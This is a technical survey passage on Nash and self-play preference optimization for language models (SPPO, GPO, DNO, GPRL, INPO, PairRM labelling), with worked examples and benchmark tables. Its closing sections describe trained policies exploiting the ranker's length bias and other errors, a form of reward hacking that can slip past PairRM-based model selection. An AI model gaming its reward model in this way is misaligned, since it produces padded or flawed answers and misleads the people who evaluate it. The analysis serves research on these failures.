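The four-response table is far from additive, so it is a hard test of these approximations. If we start from a uniform distribution, B's share is 59% after one step, 46% after two and 45% in the long run. The table compares the result with two other targets. All three use a uniform reference policy, preference scores and a KL weight of 1.

| Target | A | B | C | D |
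|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on average scores | 17% | 67% | 8% | 7% |
| Markov chain | 33% | 45% | 9% | 12% |
| Regularized Nash policy | 36% | 48% | 8% | 8% |

The chain and the game give similar answers even here, although the chain is defined without an opponent. Without the KL penalty, the same game gives A 88%. In this example, the strength of the penalty affects the answer far more than the choice between the game and the chain does.

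### Choosing from 64 samples

A developer can also compute a Nash policy without training anything. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, draw many responses to a prompt (64 in most of their comparisons), score every pair with a preference model, and solve the resulting game. Their first method, Best-of-Nash, finds the equilibrium with a linear program and returns a response drawn at random from the equilibrium mixture. The second, Nash Mirror Descent, approximates the equilibrium with repeated updates, which is faster for large samples.

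The main experiments use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write the responses and a preference model of the same size to compare them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged each chosen response against a reference answer in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, it counted as a draw. The table gives wins plus half of draws on 100 prompts per dataset.

| Dataset | One random sample | Borda's rule | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
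|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

Selecting from 64 samples clearly helps, but solving the game adds little. Best-of-Nash leads Borda by 0.9 to 3.1 points, which could easily be noise with 100 prompts. Hosseini and colleagues explain that in 73.8% of the 64-sample sets they checked, the Borda winner beat every other sample, so the Nash policy returns the same response. They argue that the equilibrium is still worth computing because Borda has no guarantee in the remaining cases. That is true, but comparing each method with one fixed reference answer doesn't test the guarantee. A better test would look for the response that does best against each method's choices.

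Hosseini and colleagues found fairly similar results on summaries with PairRM, which has a twentieth as many parameters as the Llama preference model. Summaries are short, so PairRM's input limit should matter less for them than for long answers.

They also trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen network, on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. Choosing from 128 samples, the reward model reached 64.0% and Best-of-Nash with the pairwise model reached 68.0%, compared with 47.0% for a random sample. This is close to the matched comparison missing from the evidence on joint reading, but the selection rule changed along with the model. Since Borda did almost as well as Best-of-Nash elsewhere, most of the 4-point gain, if it is real, probably comes from the pairwise model's judgments.

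In the last comparison, Hosseini and colleagues used Nash-MD to fine-tune a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its score on HelpSteer2 rose from 34.2% to 41.5%. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 50.5% with Best-of-Nash and 52.0% with Nash Mirror Descent. They trained it for only one pass through the data with one group of settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The fine-tuned model writes one response for each prompt, while the selection methods need 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons.

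Hosseini and colleagues' theory doesn't explain these results. They prove that no rival has much of an advantage over either method if the preference model is accurate and there are enough samples. But the number of samples required grows with the number of possible responses. If the preference model's typical error is 0.01, 64 samples are enough only for a language model with at most three possible responses.

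They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. In their proof, the preference model narrowly favors one response over each of the others, but one of those comparisons may be wrong. An algorithm that sees only the model's probabilities can't tell whether to trust that comparison, so even the best compromise can lose to some rival. More samples can't fix this, but more human labels on the closest pairs could.

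## Self-play training on estimated win rates

Self-play training updates the language model itself, whereas solving a game over 64 samples only improves the choice among them. The language model generates several responses to each prompt, a preference model compares them, and training makes the winning responses more likely. The updated language model then generates the next batch. Most self-play methods approximate the same update.

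### Reweighting responses by their win rate

The update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its win rate against the current policy, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{y} \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how far each update moves the policy. The update solves an RLHF problem in which the win rate is the reward, the current policy is the reference, and $\beta$ is $1/\eta$. Unlike Nash-MD, it does not pull the policy back towards the initial model.

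In the four-response table, the win rates against a uniform policy are 0.51 for A, 0.71 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.38 for D, counting each response as tied with itself. Multiplying each win rate by the step size of 2 and exponentiating gives 2.79, 4.16, 2.23 and 2.12. Dividing these by their sum gives the new policy's probabilities, which are 0.25, 0.37, 0.20 and 0.19. The new policy beats the uniform one 53.8% of the time. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) show in *Direct Nash Optimization* that an exact update never produces a policy that loses to the previous one.

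That doesn't mean the policies settle down. Repeating the update gives the following probabilities:

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 update | 25% | 37% | 20% | 19% |
| After 3 updates | 25% | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| After 6 updates | 29% | 68% | 1% | 1% |
| After 50 updates | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| After 180 updates | 44% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Average of the first 180 policies | 86% | 9% | 0% | 5% |
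| Nash policy | 82% | 9% | 0% | 9% |

B leads at first because it beats C and D so heavily. Once C and D are rare, A takes over because it narrowly beats B. D then gains on A, and B would soon gain on D, so the policies cycle even though each one beats the one before it.

### Why the average converges

After 180 updates, the average of all the policies is close to the Nash policy, and no rival beats it more than 50.3% of the time. However, always answering B would beat the latest policy 73% of the time. The average policy answers a prompt by choosing one of the past policies at random and sampling a response from it.

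This is because the update adds up win rates. After $T$ updates, a response's exponent is $\eta$ times the sum of its win rates against all the policies so far, which equals $\eta T$ times its win rate against their average $\bar\pi$. If a response kept a clear advantage over the average, its probability would eventually exceed one, which is impossible.

To turn this into a bound, note that every policy has a win rate of exactly one half against itself. A standard inequality then limits $\log Z_t$ to at most $\eta/2 + \eta^2/8$, and it follows that

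$$P(y \succ \bar\pi) \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{\eta}{8} + \frac{\log\big(1/\pi_1(y)\big)}{\eta T}$$

No rival can beat the average policy more than 52.6% of the time if training starts from a uniform policy over four responses and runs for 1,000 updates at the best step size (about 0.1). Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed this method of playing games in 1999.

For a language model, the last term is very large. If the model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of about 0.6, the whole response has a probability of about $e^{-100}$. The bound then guarantees that this response beats the average policy no more than 55% of the time only after 20,000 updates. The experiments below mostly use three rounds of sampling and training, and test the last policy instead of the average.

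After so few updates, the policy may still be closer to Borda's choice than to the Nash policy. In the table, the policy returns B 58% of the time after three updates, while the Nash policy returns it 9% of the time. Larger steps don't help here. With a step size of 20, the policy returns B 98% of the time after one update and 88% after three.

### Turning the update into a squared loss

A language model can't adjust every possible response separately, so training has to work from samples. Taking logarithms of the update gives an equation for each response:

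$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t$$

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use this equation as a regression target. Their method, SPPO, repeats four steps:

1. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare them with PairRM, and estimate each response's win rate as its average probability of beating the $K$ samples.
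3. Replace $\log Z_t$, which nobody can compute, with the constant $\eta/2$.
4. Train the policy to minimise the squared error

$$\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

A response should become more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons and less likely if it wins fewer than half. In the first step of the example, the target is to raise B's log-probability by 0.43 and lower D's by 0.25.

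The constant $\eta/2$ approximates $\log Z_t$ well when the step size is small. In the example, $\log Z_t$ is 1.04 at a step size of 2, where the constant is 1, but it would be 69.9 at a step size of 100, where the constant is 50. The loss's target for B would then be a rise of 21 in log-probability, though B's probability reaches one after a rise of only 1.4.

Another way to handle $Z_t$ is to train on the difference between two responses, so that $Z_t$ cancels, as in DPO. REBEL, another 2024 method, does this with a squared loss on the difference in win rates. Wu and colleagues object that a loss on differences can widen the gap between two responses without making the better one more likely, since both can become less likely as long as the worse one's probability falls further. SPPO gives each response its own target, which prevents this if the policy fits the targets well.

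The targets are noisy. Estimating B's win rate of 0.71 from five opponents drawn from the uniform policy gives a standard error of about 0.11. B narrowly loses to A but easily beats C and D, so the estimate depends on which opponents are drawn. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the margins in SPPO's win rates are also uncalibrated, and adjusts them according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

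In 2024, Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train two models with about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.53% against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 38.77%. Each gained more than 11 points. They report that SPPO kept improving on other benchmarks, while iterative DPO tended to get worse on them as it raised the PairRM score. They emphasise that they used no supervision from GPT-4 or other stronger models, but this applies only to the training loop, because PairRM had learned partly from GPT-4's ratings.

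### Scores instead of probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed General Preference Optimization (GPO) alongside their embedding model. This training method replaces the win rate in SPPO's loss with the average preference score. Unlike a win rate, which can't exceed one, the score has no upper limit, so GPO gives more weight to lopsided wins.

For closely matched responses, a step of 0.5 on scores has about the same effect as a step of 2 on probabilities. Starting from the uniform policy in the four-response table, these steps give B a probability of 46% under GPO and 37% under SPPO. The 9-point difference comes from B's two win rates of 0.95.

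GPO also sets $\log Z_t$ to zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that late in training the preference model can barely distinguish the new policy's responses from the old one's, so the average scores are close to zero. The approximation is therefore weakest in the first iteration, when the policy usually changes most. They prove that any other policy's advantage over the average policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but the proof uses the exact $Z_t$.

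If the scores follow Bradley-Terry, average scores again equal rewards minus a constant, so $T$ exact GPO updates produce the RLHF policy with $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$. Three iterations are equivalent to one round of RLHF with a third of the KL penalty. More iterations optimize the same reward more strongly, including any errors in it, and training has no natural stopping point.

### Higher win rates with longer answers

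Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations with SPPO and GPO. For each method, they tried a Bradley-Terry reward model and GPM, each in 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions. The table shows the final iteration's results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-turbo as both judge and opponent.

| Preference model size and method | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry / GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry / GPM | Average length, Bradley-Terry / GPM |
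|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12% / 45.61% | 40.01% / 36.06% | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20% / 48.25% | 42.21% / 37.74% | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92% / 41.64% | 42.55% / 39.45% | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56% / 41.54% | 40.37% / 38.98% | 1,969 / 3,249 |

The untrained model had a raw win rate of 23.34%, a length-controlled win rate of 23.07% and an average response length of 1,959. The paper labels the lengths as tokens, but they are probably characters, AlpacaEval's usual unit.

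GPM has a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate in every row. Its responses are 17% to 22% longer in the first three rows and 65% longer in the last. AlpacaEval controls for length by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then estimating the win rate if the lengths were equal. GPM's lead in raw win rate therefore seems to depend on its longer answers.

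With length controlled, GPM led only twice, both times in the first iteration, and it fell behind as its responses grew longer. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, GPM again had higher raw win rates but lower length-controlled ones in all four final iterations.

Longer answers may be better, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and a regression can't separate useful detail from padding. But their results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, don't show a general improvement either. GPM scored higher than Bradley-Terry in 4 of 12 comparisons, all with the 2B models. The clearest failure is the 8B GPM with GPO. In its last iteration, the average length rose from 2,115 to 3,249, both AlpacaEval win rates fell, and the MT-Bench score dropped from 8.13 to 7.54, below the untrained model's 8.03.

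They also tried dividing the log-probability term in the loss by the response's length and concluded that this can help. After one iteration with the 2B models and GPT-4o-mini as judge, the length-controlled win rates were 45.55% with GPM and 45.51% with Bradley-Terry. However, ordinary GPO had reached higher rates at the same stage, 55.66% with GPM and 53.15% with Bradley-Terry, with responses of about the same length.

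The claim that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO is also too strong. With GPT-4-turbo as judge, GPO did better than SPPO on both measures with the 2B models but worse on both with the 8B models. Part of the difference could come from the scale of the preference scores, since larger scores have the same effect as a larger step size in GPO.

### Direct Nash Optimization

In its theoretical form, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) compares two responses at a time. If their win rates against the current policy are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the policy's implicit preference between them,

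$$\sigma\!\left(\frac1\eta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\Big]\right),$$

should match $\sigma(w_1 - w_2)$. The loss is cross-entropy, and $Z_t$ cancels. Rosset and colleagues used a simpler practical version to train Orca-2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 7% to 33%, which they reported in April 2024 as the best result so far for a model of that size.

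Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the practical version from its published description. In each iteration, the model being trained writes five responses to every prompt, and GPT-4o supplies a sixth. GPT-4o then scores all six together, giving each from 0 to 6. The procedure pairs high-scoring responses with ones that score at least 2 points lower, or 1 point lower when the model's own response beats GPT-4o's. It then trains the model with DPO on these pairs and some from earlier iterations.

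GPT-4o gives each response a single score, without a pairwise model. The labels for a prompt therefore can't contain a cycle, even though the name and the theory refer to general preferences. The scores may depend on which other responses GPT-4o sees, but they still form a ranking within each query.

Over three iterations, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, so some of the gain may come from learning to sound like GPT-4o. When a larger open model from the same family replaced GPT-4o in rating the responses, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%, but GPT-4o was still the judge. Responses also grew longer, from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. Each result comes from a single training run.

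The next table shows which parts of the procedure mattered for Llama 3.1 8B. Its variants come from a separate set of runs, in which the full procedure scored 43.90%.

| Variant | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, five samples | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 |
| One sample per prompt | 44.90% | 39.68% | 3,251 |
| Seven samples per prompt | 44.15% | 38.75% | 3,116 |
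| GPT-4o's response always wins | 35.17% | 41.99% | 3,207 |
| No GPT-4o responses | 36.97% | 40.91% | 2,648 |
| No pairs from earlier iterations | 35.00% | 41.61% | 2,489 |

With a single sample, the policy's own responses are compared only with GPT-4o's, yet the length-controlled win rate is as high as with five. Comparisons among the policy's own samples, which are the basis of self-play, therefore seem to have made little difference here.

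The other differences depend heavily on the length adjustment. Removing GPT-4o's responses lowers the length-controlled win rate by 7 points but the raw win rate by less than 1. The full procedure produced the longest responses, and length control raised its score, though it usually lowers a wordy model's score. Tsai and colleagues caution that they haven't validated the adjustment for responses this long.

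### Where practical DNO departs from its theory

Tsai and colleagues identify several places where the practical procedure departs from the theory. The most important is the training target. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so $w_1 - w_2$ is at most 1 and the target $\sigma(w_1 - w_2)$ is at most 0.73. For B and D against the uniform policy, the target is 0.58. DPO uses a target of 1 for every pair.

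Rosset and colleagues justify this by multiplying the win rates by a constant and dividing $\eta$ by the same constant, which leaves the ideal update unchanged. If the constant is large enough and the two responses' win rates are far apart, the target approaches 1, so they keep only pairs with a large margin. But a gap of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 6 isn't a measured gap in win rates. When Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum margin from 1 to 5 points, the length-controlled win rate changed by at most 2.4 points, so the margin doesn't seem to matter as much as the theory suggests.

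A target of 1 also removes any indication of how far the policy should move. The exact loss is lowest at a specific ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but the DPO loss keeps falling as that ratio grows, so only the limited amount of training stops the ratio from growing further.

The data add further errors:

- GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores or numbered them inconsistently, and the prompts affected were lost.
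- Its own response was always last in the list, so any position bias fell on that response every time.
- The policy's samples were drawn once per iteration and became outdated as training changed the policy.

The convergence theorem applies to the average of all the policies, which Tsai and colleagues never tested. It also assumes that the network can represent each ideal update, but this isn't guaranteed.

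### Adding the cyclic part later

Huang and colleagues change the preference function during training. Their method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), uses the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. It relies on the model's scalar reward early in training and gives the embedding score more influence later, so that responses reach a good general level of quality before training deals with preference cycles among good responses.

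In the four-response table, the ranking part alone puts B first, with an average score of 1.42 against 0.05 for A. A game based only on that part would lead to a policy that always returns B. In the full game with preference scores, the Nash policy returns A 88% of the time. The schedule would therefore move the policy first towards B and then towards A. The ordinary update takes a similar path from B to A without a schedule, as the earlier table shows. If training ends soon after the embedding score is added, the final policy may reflect mainly the rewards.

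With a preference model based on Gemma-2B, DSPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Huang and colleagues report that this beats SPPO with either a Bradley-Terry model or GPM. DSPPO differs from these baselines in both the preference model and the schedule. The embedding score also contains part of the ranking, so introducing it later delays that part as well as the cycles.

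### Normalising each plane separately

SPPO, GPO and practical DNO generate a large batch of responses and train on it before generating more. General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), by Umer and colleagues, instead generates new responses at every training step. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group average.

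GPRL uses a GPM with three planes and groups of eight responses. In each plane, it averages a response's scores against the other seven and divides the average by the standard deviation within the group. It then adds the three results, weighted by the scale gate, and raises the probability of responses with a positive total. Umer and colleagues intend the division to stop any single plane, such as one that mostly tracks response length, from dominating training.

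The division also changes the preferences that the policy learns from, because it has the same effect as dividing each plane's scale $\lambda_l$ by the spread in that plane. If eight responses hardly differ in one plane, their tiny differences there count as much as large differences in other planes. The resulting preferences differ from those the preference model learned, and they vary from group to group.

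During training, a monitor checks whether the variation among responses has become concentrated in one plane. If it has, the monitor lowers that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. Umer and colleagues offer a proposition to explain why the design resists policies that exploit a single plane. It assumes that, after weighting, such a policy loses more in the other planes than it gains in that one, which is equivalent to the conclusion that its total is lower. A scalar reward that added up the same qualities with the same weights would also reject the policy.

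The AlpacaEval results are much better than those of the earlier methods. All these runs start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and use GPT-4-turbo as both judge and opponent.

| Training method and preference model | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Bradley-Terry 2B | 39.87% | 38.21% | 1,925 |
| GRPO, Bradley-Terry 8B | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 |
| GPRL, GPM 2B | 51.08% | 45.21% | 1,699 |
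| GPRL, GPM 8B | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 |

GPRL beats GRPO on both measures with shorter answers, so verbosity can't explain the gain. Its advantage over GPO is less clear. The 2B GPM with GPO had a raw win rate of 48.25%, almost the same as GPRL's best. GPRL has a large lead after length control because it reached that rate with responses 38% shorter. Training cut off responses at 512 tokens, which may have contributed to their brevity.

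### Non-transitive preferences or fresh samples?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, three iterations with Bradley-Terry models, which can't represent cyclic preferences, raised the length-controlled win rate by 17 to 19 points. Switching to GPM lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1 to 4 points but raised the raw win rate by 1 to 4. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require non-transitive modelling.

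The contribution of fresh samples is harder to determine. The first iteration, which uses responses from the untrained model, provided 9 to 13 points of the gain, and the next two together added 4 to 10. Those later iterations also add training, so new samples don't account for all of the later gain. Umer and colleagues list 40.3% for ordinary DPO from the same starting model and 44.7% for SimPO, a variant that needs no reference policy. Most of the self-play methods score no higher, so reaching these scores doesn't require searching for an equilibrium.

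Other work does suggest that fresh samples help. A 2025 study by Lanchantin and colleagues, cited by Tsai and colleagues, found that refreshing the responses every few updates worked as well as refreshing them at every step, and that both did much better than a fixed dataset. This agrees with the Bradley-Terry results above, where GRPO, with new responses at every step, did no better than SPPO with three batches. But in the DNO ablations, the version without GPT-4o's responses scored 37.0%, the same as DPO on a fixed dataset, though those two runs differ in data and amount of training.

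Fresh samples alone therefore don't explain GPRL's lead over GRPO, which could come from the embeddings, the separate normalisation, the monitor or better tuning. Tsai and colleagues found that the choice between two learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points, more than most differences between methods. To test whether cycles matter, one could replace the three planes with three scalar rewards, each normalised the same way, and leave everything else unchanged. If the gain remained, it would come from using several criteria, since a weighted sum of scalar rewards can't produce a cycle.

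At any one moment, a response's win rate against the policy is a single number, so each update could have come from an ordinary scalar reward. Cyclic preferences affect training only if the ranking of responses by win rate changes as the opponent changes. In the four-response table, B has the highest win rate against the uniform policy, but A has the highest after six updates. Under Bradley-Terry, the ranking is the same against every opponent. A more direct check would be to keep a fixed set of responses to each prompt, compute their win rates against the policy from each iteration, and count how often two responses switch order.

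## Small pairwise rankers as preference labellers

Self-play methods need verdicts on hundreds of thousands of response pairs. The model that judges the pairs can be much smaller than the policy. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters, and developers have used its verdicts to train policies with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters.

### The labelling loop

A simple recipe combines PairRM with DPO. Each round has four steps:

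1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, often five.
2. Compare them with PairRM and average each response's scores against the others.
3. Keep the response with the highest average as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser.
4. Train the policy with DPO on these pairs.

The next round starts from the new policy, usually with new prompts. The table gives the cost for 20,000 prompts per round and five responses per prompt.

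| | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Pairs compared | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| PairRM passes, in both orders | 400,000 | 1.2 million |
| Pairs used for DPO | 20,000 | 60,000 |

If the prompts are short, the PairRM passes take about 40% of the compute that an 8-billion-parameter reward model would need to score each response once. *S-SPPO* gives timings for a similar loop with an 8-billion-parameter policy on eight H100 processors. Each round takes about 66 minutes, including 49 for generation and labelling and 16 for training. The training time probably covers one pass through the data, since the 18 passes listed in the settings would need more computation than eight H100s can do in 16 minutes.

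### One round or three

Snorkel AI (2024), a company that sells tools for producing training data, announced in January 2024 that its 7-billion-parameter model ranked second to GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. According to the model card, Snorkel AI ran three rounds of the loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with five responses to each of 20,000 prompts per round. The raw win rate rose from 14.72% to 30.22%.

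The second-place entry scored higher, at 34.86%, because it generated 16 responses to every test prompt and returned the one PairRM ranked first. The announcement mentions PairRM only as the reward model and leaves out this step.

Three months later, Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024) explained that PairRM and AlpacaEval's judge had both favoured longer responses. Snorkel had asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to adjust for length, and the adjustment lowered Snorkel's score from 34.9% to 30.0%.

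In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) ran a single round from the same Mistral model, also using UltraFeedback prompts, five responses per prompt and PairRM. The table compares their DPO model, Snorkel's model without the 16-sample selection, and a three-round DPO baseline listed in *S-SPPO*.

| Model | Rounds | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0 | 14.7% | 17.1% | 1,676 |
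| DPO, Meng and colleagues | 1 | 24.9% | 26.8% | 1,808 |
| DPO, Snorkel | 3 | 30.2% | 26.4% | 2,736 |
| DPO, baseline in *S-SPPO* | 3 | 23.4% | 22.3% | 2,189 |

Snorkel's three rounds gave a higher raw win rate than the single round, but the two are level when length is controlled. This suggests that much of Snorkel's lead came from longer answers. It doesn't prove that later rounds are useless, because the training settings differ and Meng and colleagues tuned theirs carefully.

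### Changing the labeller

Meng and colleagues also proposed a training loss of their own, SimPO, which uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward and requires the winner to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. In July 2024, they relabelled their Llama-3-8B-Instruct data with ArmoRM, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for four of the nine losses they tried. The untrained model scored 26.0%.

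| Training loss | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% |
| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% |

All nine losses did better with ArmoRM, by 7 points on average. SimPO's gain of 9 points is not purely due to the labels, because a comparison with the settings in Meng and colleagues' code repository shows that the team also raised $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3. But new settings for SimPO can't explain the gains in the other eight losses. The most likely explanation is that ArmoRM's labels were better, even though it scores each response alone. Any advantage PairRM had from reading two responses together didn't make up for ArmoRM being 20 times larger and having different training data.

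SimPO also worked on a stronger model with ArmoRM labels. Princeton NLP's slides on the method report that Gemma-2-9B-it improved from 51.1% to 72.4% with 50,000 training examples and 16 GPU hours. There is no matching run with PairRM.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) compares two more evenly matched labellers, the scalar and pairwise models that Dong and colleagues built from Llama 3, both with 8 billion parameters. The policy is the same size and was trained for three rounds, starting from a fine-tuned model that scored 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 10.2% on Arena-Hard.

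| Training method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled), scalar / pairwise labels | Arena-Hard, scalar / pairwise labels |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% / 28.5% | 24.2% / 29.6% |
| INPO | 37.6% / 42.6% | 34.7% / 37.8% |

The pairwise labeller did better in all four comparisons, though by only 0.2 points in one. The paper presents this as evidence for modelling general preferences without Bradley-Terry. A simpler explanation is that the pairwise model is more accurate on ordinary pairs, since it also scored higher on RewardBench, where no prompt can contain a cycle.

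The pairwise model finds the best and worst of the eight responses to a prompt in 11 comparisons, instead of comparing all 28 pairs. It first compares the responses in four pairs. A knockout among the four winners then finds the best response, and a knockout among the four losers finds the worst. The last comparison checks that the best beats the worst.

This selection rule departs from INPO's theory. The INPO loss trains the policy to raise the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's by a fixed amount, so it requires only a label for which response won, not an estimate of the win rate. This is equivalent on average to fitting the difference between the two responses' win rates only if both responses are random samples from the current policy and the label is sampled according to the preference probability. The best and worst of eight responses are not random samples, so the experiments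 show that the practical recipe works well but don't test the algorithm that the proof describes.

### How a small ranker can improve a larger policy

One argument for using a small ranker to label preferences is that judging responses is easier than writing them. The policy has already written five responses, and PairRM only has to choose among them better than chance. Snorkel AI also says on its model card that a ranking model is simpler to build than a hand-annotated dataset of long answers.

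How well PairRM labels preferences depends on the task. In LLM-Blender's results on the Auto-J test, it picked the preferred answer in 61.6% of creative writing comparisons, against 66.7% for GPT-4. On code, GPT-4 led by about twice as much, 69.2% to 58.3%. Judging is not much easier than writing when the judge has to solve the problem to know which answer is correct, and on exam questions both models were right only about half the time.

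Another argument for pairing the best response with the worst is that it makes the training data less noisy. Suppose that a ranker picks the better of two random responses 60% of the time, and that response quality and the ranker's errors are both normally distributed. If it ranks five responses, its first choice is truly better than its last about 70% of the time, rising to about 74% with eight responses.

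The remaining label errors slow DPO down more than they push it in the wrong direction. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, so a wrong label cancels a right one on average. If 70% of the labels are right, the average update points in the correct direction at 40% of full strength, compared with 20% if 60% are right.

Pairing the best response with the worst helps only with random errors. If the ranker favours length as much as quality, the longer response also wins 60% of random pairs and about 70% of best-against-worst pairs, so the method strengthens the bias as much as the useful signal.

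The experiments partly support these arguments. PairRM's labels improved much larger policies, so perfect labels aren't necessary. But the gains from ArmoRM show that label quality still matters when each pair consists of the best and worst of five responses. Large gaps between winner and loser also seem less important than the theory suggests, at least with a strong labeller. When Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum gap in GPT-4o's ratings, the win rate hardly changed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares ways of choosing pairs for online DPO under a fixed labelling budget and finds that random choice is a strong baseline.

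Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) are more sceptical of preference optimization. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, they used small language models to simulate unreliable demonstrations and comparisons, and concluded that refining the labels matters more. Starting from unreliable demonstrations is harder than using PairRM with Mistral or Llama, which were already capable chat models.

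PairRM also had an advantage in these experiments because it had probably already seen comparisons for many of the prompts. UltraFeedback is one of its training datasets and the source of the prompts for Snorkel's model and the SimPO models. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, and a version of GPT-4 is AlpacaEval's judge, so some of the improvement could come from passing GPT-4's preferences to the policy through PairRM.

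### Errors that training amplifies

PairRM's preference for length doesn't always make a policy wordier, because the starting model and the training loss also affect response length. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, Llama's responses became slightly shorter after training on PairRM labels with either DPO or SimPO. Mistral's average response grew from 1,676 characters to 1,808 with DPO, but to 3,245 with CPO, another training loss.

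The same is true of a drop in arithmetic accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO with PairRM labels lowered Llama's accuracy from 68.7% to 49.8%. With ArmoRM labels, the drop was only slightly smaller, to 54.5%. CPO with PairRM labels kept accuracy at 67.4%, probably because its loss also trains the model to reproduce the winning response. Meng and colleagues found that adding such a term to SimPO with ArmoRM labels raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1%, but lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 53.7% to 41.4%.

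A fixed ranker can also become less reliable as the policy changes. Suppose PairRM overrates answers that end with a confident summary, and only 1% of the original policy's answers end that way. A test on the original policy's answers would barely reveal the problem. But each round of training makes such endings more common, and after a few rounds the mistake could affect a third of the labels. Tsai and colleagues list this staleness among the weaknesses of reward models fixed before training. Similarly, Hosseini and colleagues prove a bound for choosing among samples that multiplies the preference model's error by a measure of how far a policy can move from the base model.

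Results over several rounds are consistent with this but don't establish it. *S-SPPO* lists figures for Mistral in which iterative DPO's length-controlled win rate went from 23.8% to 24.2% and then 22.3%. IPO's fell from 23.8% to 20.1% while the average response grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. A growing preference for length could produce the same pattern without the ranker becoming less accurate.

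Using PairRM for model selection makes it harder to notice when a policy has learned to exploit the ranker. After each round, S-SPPO keeps the version of the policy with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. A policy that exploits PairRM would do well on that check, so a separate judge would be safer.

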